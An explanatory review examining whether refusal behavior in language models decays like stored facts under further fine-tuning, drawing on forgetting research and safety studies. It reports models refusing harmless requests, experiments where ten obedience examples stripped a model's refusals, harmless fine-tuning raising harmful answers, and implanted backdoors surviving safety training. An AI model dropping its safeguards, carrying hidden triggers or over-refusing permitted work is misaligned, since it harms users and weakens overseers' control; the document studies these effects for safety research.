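# Stored Knowledge and Behavioral Dispositions in Arguments About How Well AI Training Lasts

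## What do studies of forgetting measure, and what does safety training teach?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained in several rounds, and a later round can damage what an earlier one taught. Researchers call a large loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting, and have studied it mostly by checking whether a model still gets facts right. Safety training, which is supposed to stop a model from helping with harmful requests, mostly teaches a rule for how to respond in different situations, rather than facts. Arguments about how long safety training lasts often rely on findings about facts, but it is not obvious that those findings apply.

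The first and largest round of training is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge corpus, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many developers add midtraining, a shorter stage on selected text. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Post-training, which includes safety training, turns the base model into an assistant. Fine-tuning means any further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, whether by the developer or by a customer who, for example, wants the model to handle legal documents.

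### Facts, skills and dispositions

Three chemistry requests to the same model illustrate the difference between stored knowledge, a skill and a behavioral disposition. Asked for the boiling point of ammonia, the model answers −33 °C. That answer is stored knowledge, because it wasn't in the prompt and so came from the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Asked to balance the equation for burning propane, the model works out the coefficients. This is a skill, an ability that testers measure by asking the model to use it and counting successes. Asked how to make a poison, the model declines, although it may well have the relevant chemistry. Declining is a behavioral disposition, a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions.

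Some researchers say "propensity" instead. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) gives the informal version, in which a capability is what a system can do and a propensity is what it tends to do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, turn the difference into mathematics. For a capability they use a standard curve from psychological testing:

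P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's level of ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply success rises, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. More ability never lowers the chance of success. The formula for a propensity multiplies a rising curve by a falling one, so that the chance of success is proportional to σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)), where θ is now the model's tendency. The model does well when θ lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and badly outside that range. The paper's example is a choice between $10 for certain, $30 with a 50 percent chance and $500 with a 1 percent chance. The middle option is worth most on average, and a model that is too reckless or too timid will miss it. If u goes to infinity, the falling curve approaches 1 and the capability formula returns, so a capability is the special case with no upper limit.

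Refusal was not one of the four propensities they tested, but it fits the pattern. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) uses pairs of similarly worded requests, such as one for step-by-step instructions for making a dangerous toxin at home and another for step-by-step instructions for storing cleaning chemicals at home safely. A model fails if it refuses both or answers both. A fact such as the boiling point of ammonia carries no similar risk, because a model cannot know it too well.

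The categories overlap, and skills are hard to place in just one. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026), a framework for tracking what models lose in post-training, sorts abilities into what a model can do, what it will do by default, and how it carries out instructions. It puts skills such as arithmetic and coding in the first group, along with factual knowledge. This is reasonable because tests of both have right answers, but skills also depend on habits. A model that balances equations by writing out its steps may fail once it has picked up a habit of giving short answers, and its lower score would then reflect a change in disposition.

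Refusal overlaps with knowledge because a model cannot refuse harmful requests selectively unless something in it registers which ones are harmful. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports two distinct "directions" inside models, which are patterns of internal activity that experimenters can strengthen. Strengthening the harmfulness direction can make a model treat harmless instructions as harmful. Strengthening the refusal direction tends to make it refuse without reversing its internal assessment of harm. The paper also reports that a model may refuse a request it represents as harmless. So refusing a request about poison takes both recognition of the danger, which looks much like stored knowledge, and a rule that connects recognition to refusal. When a model stops refusing, either part may have failed, and researchers cannot tell which by counting refusals.

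### From addition tables to language models

Research on catastrophic forgetting began with simple arithmetic. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a neural network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one, until it got every sum right. Then they trained it on the 17 sums that involve a two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a review of the first decade of work, reports that correct answers on the old sums fell from 100 percent to 20 percent within one to five learning trials on the new ones. Five trials later they had fallen to 1 percent, and by the fifteenth trial to zero. People who learn one list of word pairs and then a competing list forget the first far more gradually. French traces the network's problem to its use of a single set of weights for all the sums. Adjusting those weights for new sums disturbs the old ones, but sharing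 them is also what lets the network generalize.

Those early studies used a strict test, counting an item as forgotten if any output unit strayed more than 0.5 from its original target. Hetherington and Seidenberg proposed measuring how long the network takes to relearn the old material, a method borrowed from the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus. Networks that seemed to have lost everything often relearned it very quickly. These relearning savings suggest that something had survived, though later experiments also found deeper forgetting.

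French's review describes an experiment in which rats learned to press a lever for food 40 seconds into a trial, then learned an 8-second interval, then went back to 40. Relearning the 40-second interval took as long as learning it the first time, so there were no savings. Rats that had learned both intervals together could later switch between them rapidly. Pressing a lever at the right moment is closer to a disposition than to knowing a fact, and how well the rats retained it depended on whether they had learned the two intervals in sequence or together.

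Researchers later reported catastrophic forgetting in image classifiers, in systems that learn by trial and error, and eventually in language models. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) sketch this history in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* and warn that measurements of forgetting can mislead. They pretrained a model on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, then fine-tuned it on new people whose details overlapped only with set B. Recall of A collapsed, then partly recovered even though no fact from A reappeared in training, before beginning a slow and lasting decline. A researcher who tested the model when recall was lowest would have concluded that the facts were gone. Other researchers had already named this effect spurious forgetting, meaning a loss of performance in which the underlying knowledge survives.

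Facts are practical for studying forgetting because experimenters can invent the people the facts describe, and so know exactly what the model had learned about them beforehand. They can also check whether the model still stores an answer it fails to produce. It is harder to check in this way whether a model retains a tendency to refuse.

### What earlier studies tested

Thede and colleagues list 13 earlier studies of forgetting in language models and mark which abilities each one covered. Nine tested factual knowledge, five learning from examples in the prompt, five robustness to things like a change of language, three reasoning, and two instruction following. Two tested willingness to answer, which includes refusal. Comparing factual knowledge with willingness to answer requires measuring both in the same models, and only one study, by Harmon and colleagues in 2025, is marked as covering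 both.

The count deserves some caution because Thede and colleagues compiled the list to show a gap that their own framework fills. Their text also mentions two alignment studies, by Fernando and colleagues and by Lin and colleagues, as examples of work on a narrow set of behaviors such as refusal, yet neither has a mark in the willingness row. Counting them would raise the total to four of 13. The list also covers research on forgetting, whereas AI safety researchers have measured the loss of refusal after fine-tuning many times, usually without checking what happened to the model's knowledge of chemistry or history.

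Safety research also uses the vocabulary of forgetting. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) introduces catastrophic forgetting as the degradation of previously acquired knowledge, then measures it as a change in the rate of misaligned answers. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes it as new training erasing existing knowledge, and proposes this as the largest contributor to a drop in safety after fine-tuning. That explanation may be correct, but a drop in safe answers is a change in behavior and does not by itself establish that the model has lost any knowledge.

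### The disputed argument

The same move from knowledge to behavior supports a common argument about the weakness of safety training:

1. A model retains what it trained on at length.
2. Safety training is a small share of a model's training.
3. Therefore safety behavior is shallow, and a modest amount of further training can remove it.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment Pretraining* that tendencies acquired early may be hard to overwrite, because pretraining accounts for most of the computing power and data that go into a model. They also cite work on "elasticity", the claimed tendency of fine-tuned models to return to their pretraining behavior. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) summarizes a broader literature that describes post-training alignment as fundamentally shallow, including a theory that how well a learned behavior holds up depends on the size of the dataset that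 taught it.

Premise 1 is weaker than it looks. McCloskey and Cohen's network had learned its sums perfectly and still lost all of them in 15 trials. French describes a result that is a better precedent for language models. After a network has trained on random samples from a highly regular domain, later learning in that domain no longer causes catastrophic interference. Pretraining on a vast range of text is somewhat like this. But French explains the result by saying that new items resemble the old ones and so do not disturb them. On that account, the safety of the old material depends more on what the network learns next than on hours of practice.

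Premise 2 is better supported, at least for safety. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil et al., 2026) collects the token counts for two openly documented models.

| Model | Pretraining | Midtraining | Post-training | Post-training share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.93 trillion | 150 billion | 45 billion | about 0.7% |
| SmolLM3 | 8 trillion | 3.2 trillion | 37.5 billion | about 0.3% |

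Safety data is only a fraction of the last stage of training. In the main fine-tuning run of Tice and colleagues, 150,000 of 2.15 million conversations concerned safety. The whole run used about 4 billion tokens, compared with 550 billion for the base model. If the safety conversations were of average length, they made up roughly one in 2,000 of all training tokens.

Post-training as a whole need not be so small, however. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) looked for the best split of a computing budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards successful answers. The best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20 percent in a model with 50 million parameters to about 28 percent in one with 680 million. These models are tiny, and they were trained for reasoning rather than refusal. The stages also share some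 data. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists about 1.1 billion tokens of instruction data, reused from an earlier post-training dataset, in its 100-billion-token midtraining mix. So "a small share of training" fairly describes the safety data in these open models, but not post-training in general.

The word "shallow" is also confusing, partly because of a related idea called the superficial alignment hypothesis. This hypothesis holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment only teaches it which format to use with people. Supporters point out that a base model can learn to follow instructions well from 1,000 examples, or by adjusting under 1 percent of its parameters, and that a well-designed prompt sometimes achieves this with no training at all. Critics answer that on many tasks performance keeps improving with much more post-training.

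Vergara-Browne and colleagues think the two sides misunderstand each other because nobody had defined the terms. They propose to measure the complexity of a task, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on the task when it has access to the model's weights. Nobody can compute that length exactly, but any program that reaches the score sets an upper bound. For some of their tasks, 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance, about the size of one image file. The tasks were school mathematics, translation and instruction following, but not refusal, and they write "adapted" where others write "aligned" to avoid confusion with AI safety. The result shows that a pretrained model needs very little added to it to do some tasks well. It does not show that a small addition is easy to remove, which the argument requires.

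Even if both premises are true, the conclusion also depends on the premise that a model keeps and loses dispositions in the same way as facts. People seldom state this third premise, and there are reasons to doubt it. A model that has lost a fact gives a wrong answer or none, whereas a model that has stopped refusing a request answers it with abilities it had all along. New training also affects the two differently. For example, a dataset of helpful replies to ordinary questions contains nothing that contradicts the boiling point of ammonia, but every example in it trains the model to answer.

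### Three views of the hidden premise

Some researchers accept the premise because they think one process causes the loss of both facts and rules. Both are stored in the same weights, and training adjusts those weights regardless of what they encode. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), for example, treats the loss of safety guardrails after later fine-tuning and the loss of mathematical accuracy after training on code as two instances of one problem. Its remedy for both is to initially train the model so that its performance holds up when later updates change its weights. Success in both settings would be only weak evidence for a single process, because a method that makes a model less sensitive to change in general should help whatever the cause of the loss. A better test would be to give a model equal amounts of training on a fact and a disposition, train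 it on something else, and see whether the two decline together.

On a second view, stored knowledge and behavioral dispositions are different kinds of learning, and how well one lasts is a poor guide to how well the other does. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, describes a "shallow alignment hypothesis" on which some post-training changes refusal more readily than it changes a model's broader knowledge and reasoning. *Beyond Safe Data* cites findings that a single internal direction can mediate refusal and that safety behavior relies on a small fraction of a model's neurons. If so, refusal works more like a switch than like a body of stored knowledge. The survey notes that the evidence comes from selected models and settings, and that finding a localized component for refusal does not make safety as a whole a filter added at the end. Refusal also depends on recognizing harm, which requires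 stored knowledge, so the two kinds of learning are not fully separate.

The remaining view is that durability depends on how developers trained something, whether it is knowledge or a disposition. Two papers trace the weakness of safety training to the mechanics of the training itself. Safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response, which *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes to a training signal that is concentrated there and fades in later tokens. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers a theorem to the same effect. A base model is already good at continuing a sufficiently long opening consistently, so it can complete a refusal when given the first words. The later tokens therefore produce little error for training to correct, and their probabilities barely change. The same is true at each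 further training step.

That explanation applies to facts and dispositions alike. A fact taught in the same lopsided way should be just as fragile, and a refusal taught at every position in a response should be sturdier. The theorem concerns only where in a response the changes fall, so it does not show how quickly later training reverses them. *Beyond Safe Data* provides weak support for this view in the same passage that calls post-training alignment shallow. It cites a 2024 experiment in which deliberately implanted backdoors, hidden behaviors that a particular trigger sets off, persisted through several kinds of safety training. Those backdoors were also dispositions, and developers had installed them without a second pretraining run.

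## When a model is trained further, do its knowledge and its dispositions decline together?

Thede and colleagues measured knowledge and dispositions before and after the same training in seven Llama, Gemma and Qwen models that their developers had already trained as assistants. They trained each model on legal material and, in a separate run, on medical material, with general examples mixed in. Then they measured what each model could do, what it did by default and how it carried out instructions.

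The researchers used two training methods. In instruction fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce the answers in the training data. In direct preference optimization (DPO), each prompt comes with a better and a worse answer, and the model learns to favor the better one. DPO measures that preference against a frozen copy of the original model, which discourages large departures from it.

To put dozens of measures on one scale, Thede and colleagues report relative change:

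relative change = (score after − score before) / score before

A model whose accuracy falls from 80 to 76 percent scores −5 percent. They count a fall of less than 1 percent as no forgetting and one of more than 20 percent as catastrophic. These are results for legal data, averaged over the models in each family:

| Measure | Training | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and skills | Instruction fine-tuning | −4.3% | −11.3% | stable |
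| Multilingual skill | Instruction fine-tuning | −29.4% | little change | large drop |
| Compliance with underspecified requests | Instruction fine-tuning | −17.5% | −54.9% | little change |
| Length of answers | Instruction fine-tuning | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
| Refusal of unsafe requests | DPO | −7.1% | little change | −1.1% |

DPO did much less damage than instruction fine-tuning. It largely preserved knowledge, shortened answers by at most 6.7 percent and reduced multilingual skill by about 9 percent. The gap remained when Thede and colleagues used the same amount and mix of data and the same learning rate for both methods, with an average decline of 2.7 percent for DPO and 12.7 percent for instruction fine-tuning.

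At first sight, dispositions declined more than knowledge. The first row even overstates the loss of facts, because math and coding tests account for most of the drop. Instruction following, from the third group of measures, fell 13.5 percent in Llama models after instruction fine-tuning but less than 3 percent in the other two families.

Refusal changed in both directions, which complicates this picture. After DPO, Llama models refused fewer unsafe requests. After instruction fine-tuning, Llama and Gemma models more often refused incomplete requests, which Thede and colleagues made by cutting the last 100 tokens, including the question, from long prompts. The contrast may partly reflect the different training methods. Still, the relative-change score counts both changes as losses, although the first makes a model too willing to answer and the second makes it too reluctant.

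It is also debatable whether the second change is a loss. According to the paper, the right response to an incomplete request is to notice that something is missing, but its metric counts any attempt to answer as compliance. A model that invented a question and answered it could get full marks. Thede and colleagues acknowledge that refusing more of these requests could be a sensible, conservative default, and that shorter answers suit some uses.

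The other complication is that multilingual skill fell more than most behaviors did in Llama models. After training on legal data, the largest Qwen model scored 0.4 percent higher on a broad knowledge test and 16.4 percent lower on multilingual tests, while its answers became only 4.3 percent shorter. If dispositions were simply more fragile than abilities, multilingual scores should have fallen less than answer length.

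### What a percentage change can show

If a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and its refusals then fall by 7.1 percent, as Llama's did, it refuses about 84. Its harmful answers rise from 10 to about 16, an increase of more than 60 percent. Whether the change is larger or smaller than an 11.3 percent loss of knowledge therefore depends on whether one counts refusals or harmful answers.

Guessing also makes relative declines hard to compare. On a test with four options per question, a model that knows nothing still gets about 25 percent right. A model whose accuracy falls from 60 to 25 percent has lost everything the test can detect, yet its relative change is only −58 percent. Refusal rates have no such floor and can fall by 100 percent. A five-point loss is 10 percent of a score of 50 but under 6 percent of a score of 90, and Thede and colleagues warn that this makes models with high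 starting scores look more stable. Answer length isn't a success rate, so a 39 percent fall in length is not obviously worse than a 29 percent fall in multilingual accuracy.

Comparisons within a single measure are safer than comparisons between measures. The table supports the conclusion that instruction fine-tuning shortened Gemma's answers far more than Qwen's, but not that Gemma lost three times as much of its default style as of its knowledge.

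A rank correlation avoids the problem of units because it depends only on whether the training runs that lost most on one measure also lost most on another. Thede and colleagues calculated it for every pair of their measures. The median strength was 0.21, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Two thirds of pairs were below 0.3, and 5 percent were strongly related. This is evidence against a single process that degrades everything at a similar rate, although noisy measurements would also weaken the correlations. The median includes pairs within knowledge and within dispositions as well as pairs across the two, so it is not evidence that they form two separate blocks.

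### Counting forgotten answers one by one

An average score can stay level while a model loses some facts and gains others, so Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues compared answers to individual questions in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025). They gave the same multiple-choice tests to almost 30 pairs of models, each with one model from before a stage of training and one from after it. They counted a question as forgotten if the earlier model got it right and the later one got it wrong.

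Some of those changes are just luck, so they subtract the number that guessing would produce:

forgetting by chance = (1 − a)/(k − 1) × (1 − b)

Here a is accuracy before training, b is accuracy afterwards, and k is the number of options. The first factor estimates the share of questions the original model guessed correctly, and the second is the share the later model gets wrong. If accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80 to 70 percent, guessing alone accounts for 2 percentage points of apparent forgetting.

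Turning base models into assistants caused modest losses by this measure. Qwen2.5 models forgot between 6.7 and 8.5 percent of all questions, depending on their size, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model forgot 10.8 percent. The losses varied by subject. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model forgot 16.5 percent of questions in a category called culture, which covers sports and film recommendations, but only 4.2 percent in math. It also went from wrong to right answers on 19 percent of all math questions, after the same correction for guessing. Across all subjects, it gained more correct answers than it lost.

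Part of the measured forgetting was a loss of the habit of answering in the requested format, not a loss of knowledge. Some models with extra training on code answered a question about a US president and then added a block of code, which made it hard for the scoring software to find the answer. Showing the model a few worked examples first reduced the apparent loss. Harmon and colleagues say that their measure may count knowledge as forgotten when the model still has it but the test failed to draw it out.

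Harmon and colleagues did not count refusals in their study, although Thede and colleagues list it as covering willingness to answer. Its safety category consists of multiple-choice questions about ethics, truthfulness and safety, so it is closer to a test of what a model knows about harm.

Harmon and colleagues report the most that a model could have forgotten in each category, so one can calculate the share of its correct answers that each model lost. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model with further training in mathematics lost 54 percent of what it could have lost on the safety questions and 53 percent on all questions. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to reason about code lost 28 percent on both. The two shares are within four percentage points of each other in all 12 models with results for the safety category. Answers about safety therefore seem to last about as well as other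 answers. But a model's refusals could weaken much faster if the rule that connects recognizing harm to declining fails.

### Refusal after harmless training

Qi and colleagues made the best-known case that refusal is easy to damage. They reported in 2023 that fine-tuning an assistant can weaken its safety behavior even when the data is harmless and nobody intends the effect. Later experiments have reproduced this, but not in every model.

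In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small models, a Qwen and a Llama, on several datasets, including one of just 100 school math problems. They then sent each model 520 harmful requests and had another model rate the replies from 1 (harmless) to 5. After training on the math problems, Qwen's average rating rose from 1.24 to 3.42, while Llama's rose only from 1.11 to 1.38. With LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them, Qwen's average reached 3.63, while Llama's was 1.10, slightly safer than before. The researchers write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but this Llama result is an exception, as is an identical one after training on dialogue summaries.

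Those experiments did not track the models' other abilities. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, measured ability alongside safety. They fine-tuned four models, with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, on five harmless datasets. Four of the datasets contained questions with checkable answers, such as math problems and science questions. After each of five passes through the data, they tested accuracy on the new task and sent the model 1,840 unsafe prompts.

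Accuracy rose almost throughout. Harmful replies generally became more common during the first two passes, then less common. By the end, only the smallest model, a 1-billion-parameter Llama, was more harmful on average than at the start. The two largest models were about as harmful as at the start, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had become safer. A researcher who stopped after one pass would have reported a loss of safety that had mostly disappeared by the fifth. The accuracy figures cover only the task the models were learning, so they don't show whether older knowledge survived. But safety did not simply get worse as the models learned more of the new task.

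Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that some apparent losses of safety were artifacts. Models fine-tuned on multiple-choice or yes/no questions sometimes answered harmful requests with a single letter or word, and Llama Guard, the model that judged the replies, marked many of these as unsafe. A reply of "B" to a request for dangerous instructions gives the requester no help, so these ratings reflected a lost ability to hold a conversation rather than a loss of safety.

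Even after training on ordinary instructions, where garbled replies were unlikely, a judge of harmfulness and a judge of refusal gave inconsistent results about how the models had changed. This matters for Thede and colleagues' results because they also rely on a language model to classify refusals. They repeated their scoring with other judges and found that the relative changes typically differed by about 1 percentage point. This suggests that the choice of judge made little difference, but several judges could misclassify the same strange reply in the same way.

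### Why unrelated training might change refusal

It is odd that training on math problems affects refusal at all, because safety behavior seems to depend on only a few of the directions in which a model's weights can move. If 100 directions out of a billion matter, a random change to the weights would put about one ten-millionth of its squared length into them. Training on an unrelated task should almost always move the weights very little in those directions.

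Springer and colleagues propose that training starts out by missing and then curves. For a short training time t, the change in the weights is approximately

−t·g + (t²/2)·(∇g)g

where g is the gradient, the direction in which the error on the new task rises fastest. The first term is a straight line downhill. The second describes how the path bends as the slope changes underfoot. Even if the straight line avoids the directions that matter for safety, the bend may lead into them. Movement into those directions then grows with t². Damage grows with the square of that movement, and so with t⁴, which means that doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16.

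The theorem gives a lower bound on damage early in training, and it needs three conditions: the sensitive directions must be few and steep, the first steps must nearly avoid them, and the path must bend towards them. Springer and colleagues found support for the first. They did not measure the bending, because that requires too much computation for models of this size. Instead they measured how far each finished model had moved in the sensitive directions. This score separated most of the damaging datasets from the harmless ones when they had trained all of a model's weights, but not when they had used LoRA. So there is some evidence that movement in these directions matters, but none yet that curvature causes that movement. Springer and colleagues call the loss of safety "structurally inevitable", but that claim holds only where all three conditions do.

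The theory also doesn't explain why refusal should be more fragile than knowledge. It defines an alignment skill by how much probability a model gives to ideal replies to some set of prompts. Answering "−33 °C" to a question about ammonia's boiling point fits that definition as well as a refusal does. For refusal to decline faster, it would have to depend on fewer or steeper directions than knowledge. Springer and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment that suggests it does. Removing 3 percent of a model's weights, chosen for their role in safety, destroyed its safety behavior, while removing a similar share elsewhere left its capabilities intact. But the experiment compares one behavior with a model's general ability, and a single fact may also depend on very few weights.

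*When Thinking Backfires* offers a different explanation, in which refusal and mathematical reasoning use some of the same neurons, so training one can disturb the other. The researchers first trained eight models on each of three sets of math problems. On average, the share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer rose by about 1 percentage point after training on either of two sets, and by about 5 points after training on the third, GSM8k, which contains multi-step word problems. After GSM8k, one model's rate rose by 14 points, while two others became very slightly safer. When the researchers instead trained the models to copy text from the same problems, the average rate hardly changed, so exposure to the wording of math problems was not the cause.

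To look for shared neurons, they compared each model's activity on harmful requests with its activity on versions reworded to make refusal certain. They then switched off the neurons that responded most strongly to the reworded requests. Harmful answers rose by 13 points, whereas switching off the same number of random neurons reduced them by 2. Math accuracy fell by 18 points, compared with 7 for the random neurons. This is good evidence that the selected neurons contribute to both refusal and math, but weaker evidence of a special link between the two, since highly active neurons might be important for almost everything a model does.

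The researchers then built a score that is high when activity on safety prompts shrinks while activity on math prompts grows. Across eight checkpoints of one Qwen model, the score's correlation with the rise in harmful answers was 0.89. The average correlation over four models was 0.65, and in one of them it was only 0.30.

If this explanation is right, refusal would decline as mathematical skill improved. The losses would depend on which neurons the new task needs, and a disposition that shared few of them might survive well. The copying experiment fits this explanation, as does the large effect of the worked solutions' style. Training on solutions edited to include lazy habits, such as looking for confirmation of a first guess, increased harmful answers in all eight models, while training on solutions of similar length without those habits reduced them in five.

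However, some of the effect may not come from training. Qwen3 models have a setting that turns written reasoning on or off. Turning it on in the 4-billion-parameter version raised the share of harmful requests that got harmful answers from 15 to 23 percent, and raised math accuracy from 8 to 35 percent. The weights are the same in both settings, so the model had not forgotten anything.

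## When refusal disappears, has it been erased or hidden?

A developer may use more than 100,000 examples to teach a model to behave safely, yet ten further examples can stop it from refusing harmful requests. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) found it implausible that so few examples could erase the safety training. They argued that it survives, as facts do in what they named "spurious forgetting". They tested the idea on invented facts and on refusal, and in both cases a little training brought the lost behavior back. But this is much better evidence of survival for facts than for refusal.

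### Recovering facts

Zheng and colleagues invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. They trained a new language model on statements about 100,000 of these people, then trained it to answer questions about them. Next, they trained it on questions about 20,000 people who weren't in its earlier training data. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100 percent to about 10 percent.

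To test whether the old facts were gone, they took copies of the model from many points in its training. They gave each copy one pass through half of the old questions, with answers, then tested it on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps got nearly all of the held-out questions right. A copy from the end of training on the new people still got 96 percent right.

Nobody can work out Curtis Emley's birthday from the birthdays of other invented people, so the practice questions could restore the model's ability to answer without supplying the answers to the held-out half. A model without those facts might occasionally guess a city correctly, but it couldn't reach 96 percent. The scoring makes the result stronger, because the 96 percent requires the whole answer to be correct, while the earlier drop to 10 percent was measured on only the first token.

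A skill can also return without any practice. Zheng and colleagues trained a Llama model on eight real tasks in turn, including classifying the tone of discussions about monetary policy. Its score on that task started at 71 percent, fell to zero after it trained on science questions, and rose back to 62 percent after it trained on arithmetic. Arithmetic problems contain nothing about monetary policy, so the skill must have survived. When the model scored zero, it was probably giving its answers in the wrong form, because even guessing should get some classifications right.

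### Ten refusals

For the safety experiment, Zheng and colleagues used Llama-2-7B-Chat, which refused every harmful request in their test. They trained it on ten examples meant to make it unconditionally obedient. After ten passes through those examples, or just ten training steps, the model complied with 99.8 percent of the harmful requests. They then had the original model write refusals to ten different harmful instructions and trained the obedient model on those refusals for ten passes. Compliance fell to 0.77 percent.

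This resembles the recovery of the invented facts, but the practice examples played a different role. Each held-out question about a person had its own answer, which the practice questions did not contain, whereas the correct response to every harmful request in the safety test was to refuse, as all ten practice examples demonstrated. A model that had never learned to refuse might have picked up the rule from those examples.

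The recovered model might also have learned a much cruder rule. The test contained only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would have scored perfectly. In one of the ten practice examples, the refusal treated a harmless question about how to evict a tenant legally as if it were about illegal eviction. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, argue that ordinary safety training often has this effect, because models learn to treat harmless wording in the training examples as a cue to refuse. A better test would include harmless requests that sound dangerous. If the recovered model answered the same ones as the original and wrongly refused the same ones, the old rule would be more likely to have returned.

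The theory of spurious forgetting also fits refusal awkwardly. Zheng and colleagues summarize it as

task performance = task alignment + underlying knowledge

"Task alignment" here means a model's ability to apply its knowledge to a particular kind of task, not its agreement with human values. In the case of the invented people, knowledge and task alignment are easy to separate, because the model still stored the birthdays but had lost the habit of giving them in reply to questions. Refusal, however, is itself a habit of replying. If it counts as task alignment, a model that has lost its task alignment has lost refusal too, even if its knowledge of what is harmful is intact.

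Later work has not addressed this difficulty. *Real-Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Wang, 2025) argues that alignment confined to the first few tokens of an answer explains both spurious forgetting and why fine-tuning removes safety behavior so easily. But Wang measured the depth of alignment on text classification tasks, such as sorting newsgroup posts by topic, which involve no harmful requests.

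### Relearning savings and the missing control

Relearning savings offer a way to tell recovery from new learning:

savings = 1 − (cost of relearning ÷ cost of learning for the first time)

Suppose a model that has lost its refusal needs 10 examples to refuse 99 percent of harmful requests again. If a comparable model that never had safety training needs 200 examples to reach the same level, the savings are 1 − 10/200, or 95 percent, and something valuable must have survived. If the comparison model needs 12, the savings are only 17 percent. If it also needs 10, there are no savings, and refusal is just easy to learn. Zheng and colleagues measured how many examples relearning took, but not how many it takes to learn refusal for the first time. Their figure of ten is also an upper limit, because fewer examples might have been enough.

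In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, Zhou (2026) made this comparison for facts. Zhou taught copies of a small Qwen model invented facts, such as that zoridium is the element of Myrorak, a fictional place or person. For each fact, one copy learned the pairing. Another saw "Myrorak" and "zoridium" equally often but never together, and a third learned the wrong element for Myrorak. Zhou then trained all the copies on the same stream of new facts, which made the learned pairings harder to recall.

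When Zhou taught the pairings again, the copies that had once learned them needed about 0.69 fewer training steps than the copies that had only seen the words. New facts took 3.7 to 4.0 steps, so the savings were about 18 percent. Copies that had learned a wrong answer had no such advantage, which suggests that practice at answering the question was not enough to produce it. The percentage is less certain than the advantage, because the new facts were a separate set. The model had only partly forgotten the old pairings when relearning began, but the advantage remained after Zhou adjusted for this.

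These numbers are a reason to be cautious about the ten refusals. The model had certainly learned the facts before, yet relearning them saved less than one step, because the model also learned completely new facts quickly. Fast relearning is therefore weak evidence that the original learning survived, unless we know how fast first-time learning would have been.

The method also works for skills. *Lost but not erased* (2026) studied speech models that had learned one language and then switched completely to another, as some adopted children do. It reports that these "adoptee" models had an advantage when they trained on the forgotten language again. The researchers then swapped layers between the adoptee models and comparison models to find where the advantage came from.

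The missing control for refusal would start with two copies of the same base model. A developer would turn both into assistants with the same data, except that only one copy would receive safety examples. Both would then go through the same obedience training and receive the same ten refusals, with the same learning rate and number of passes. After every step, the developer would test both on harmful requests and on harmless ones that sound similar. If the copy with safety training recovered much sooner, or became selective while the other learned to refuse almost everything, then some effect of the safety training had survived. If the two improved at the same rate, both had probably learned to refuse from the ten examples.

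The source of the ten refusals also matters. Zheng and colleagues used refusals generated by the original model, which the damaged version might reproduce especially easily. Refusals from an unrelated model would make the comparison fairer.

### How easily can a model learn to refuse?

Existing studies supply only parts of this comparison. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model different amounts of safety training. With 256 examples, the model complied with only 2 or 3 percent of harmful requests in one test and 2 to 6 percent in another. But it answered only 39 to 71 percent of the harmless requests in XSTest, a test that includes innocent questions with alarming wording. The highest rate came from training responses that explained what was wrong with the request without stating a refusal. When the responses only stated a refusal, more data made the model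 less selective, and the share of harmless requests it answered fell from 48 percent with 256 examples to 24 percent with 1,024.

Zheng and colleagues' ten examples are 96 percent fewer than those 256, but this difference doesn't reliably measure how many examples relearning saved. The researchers who used 256 tried no smaller number, and the models and training methods differed. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024), which taught base models to refuse, also used at least 100 refusals. Neither study shows what effect ten examples would have had.

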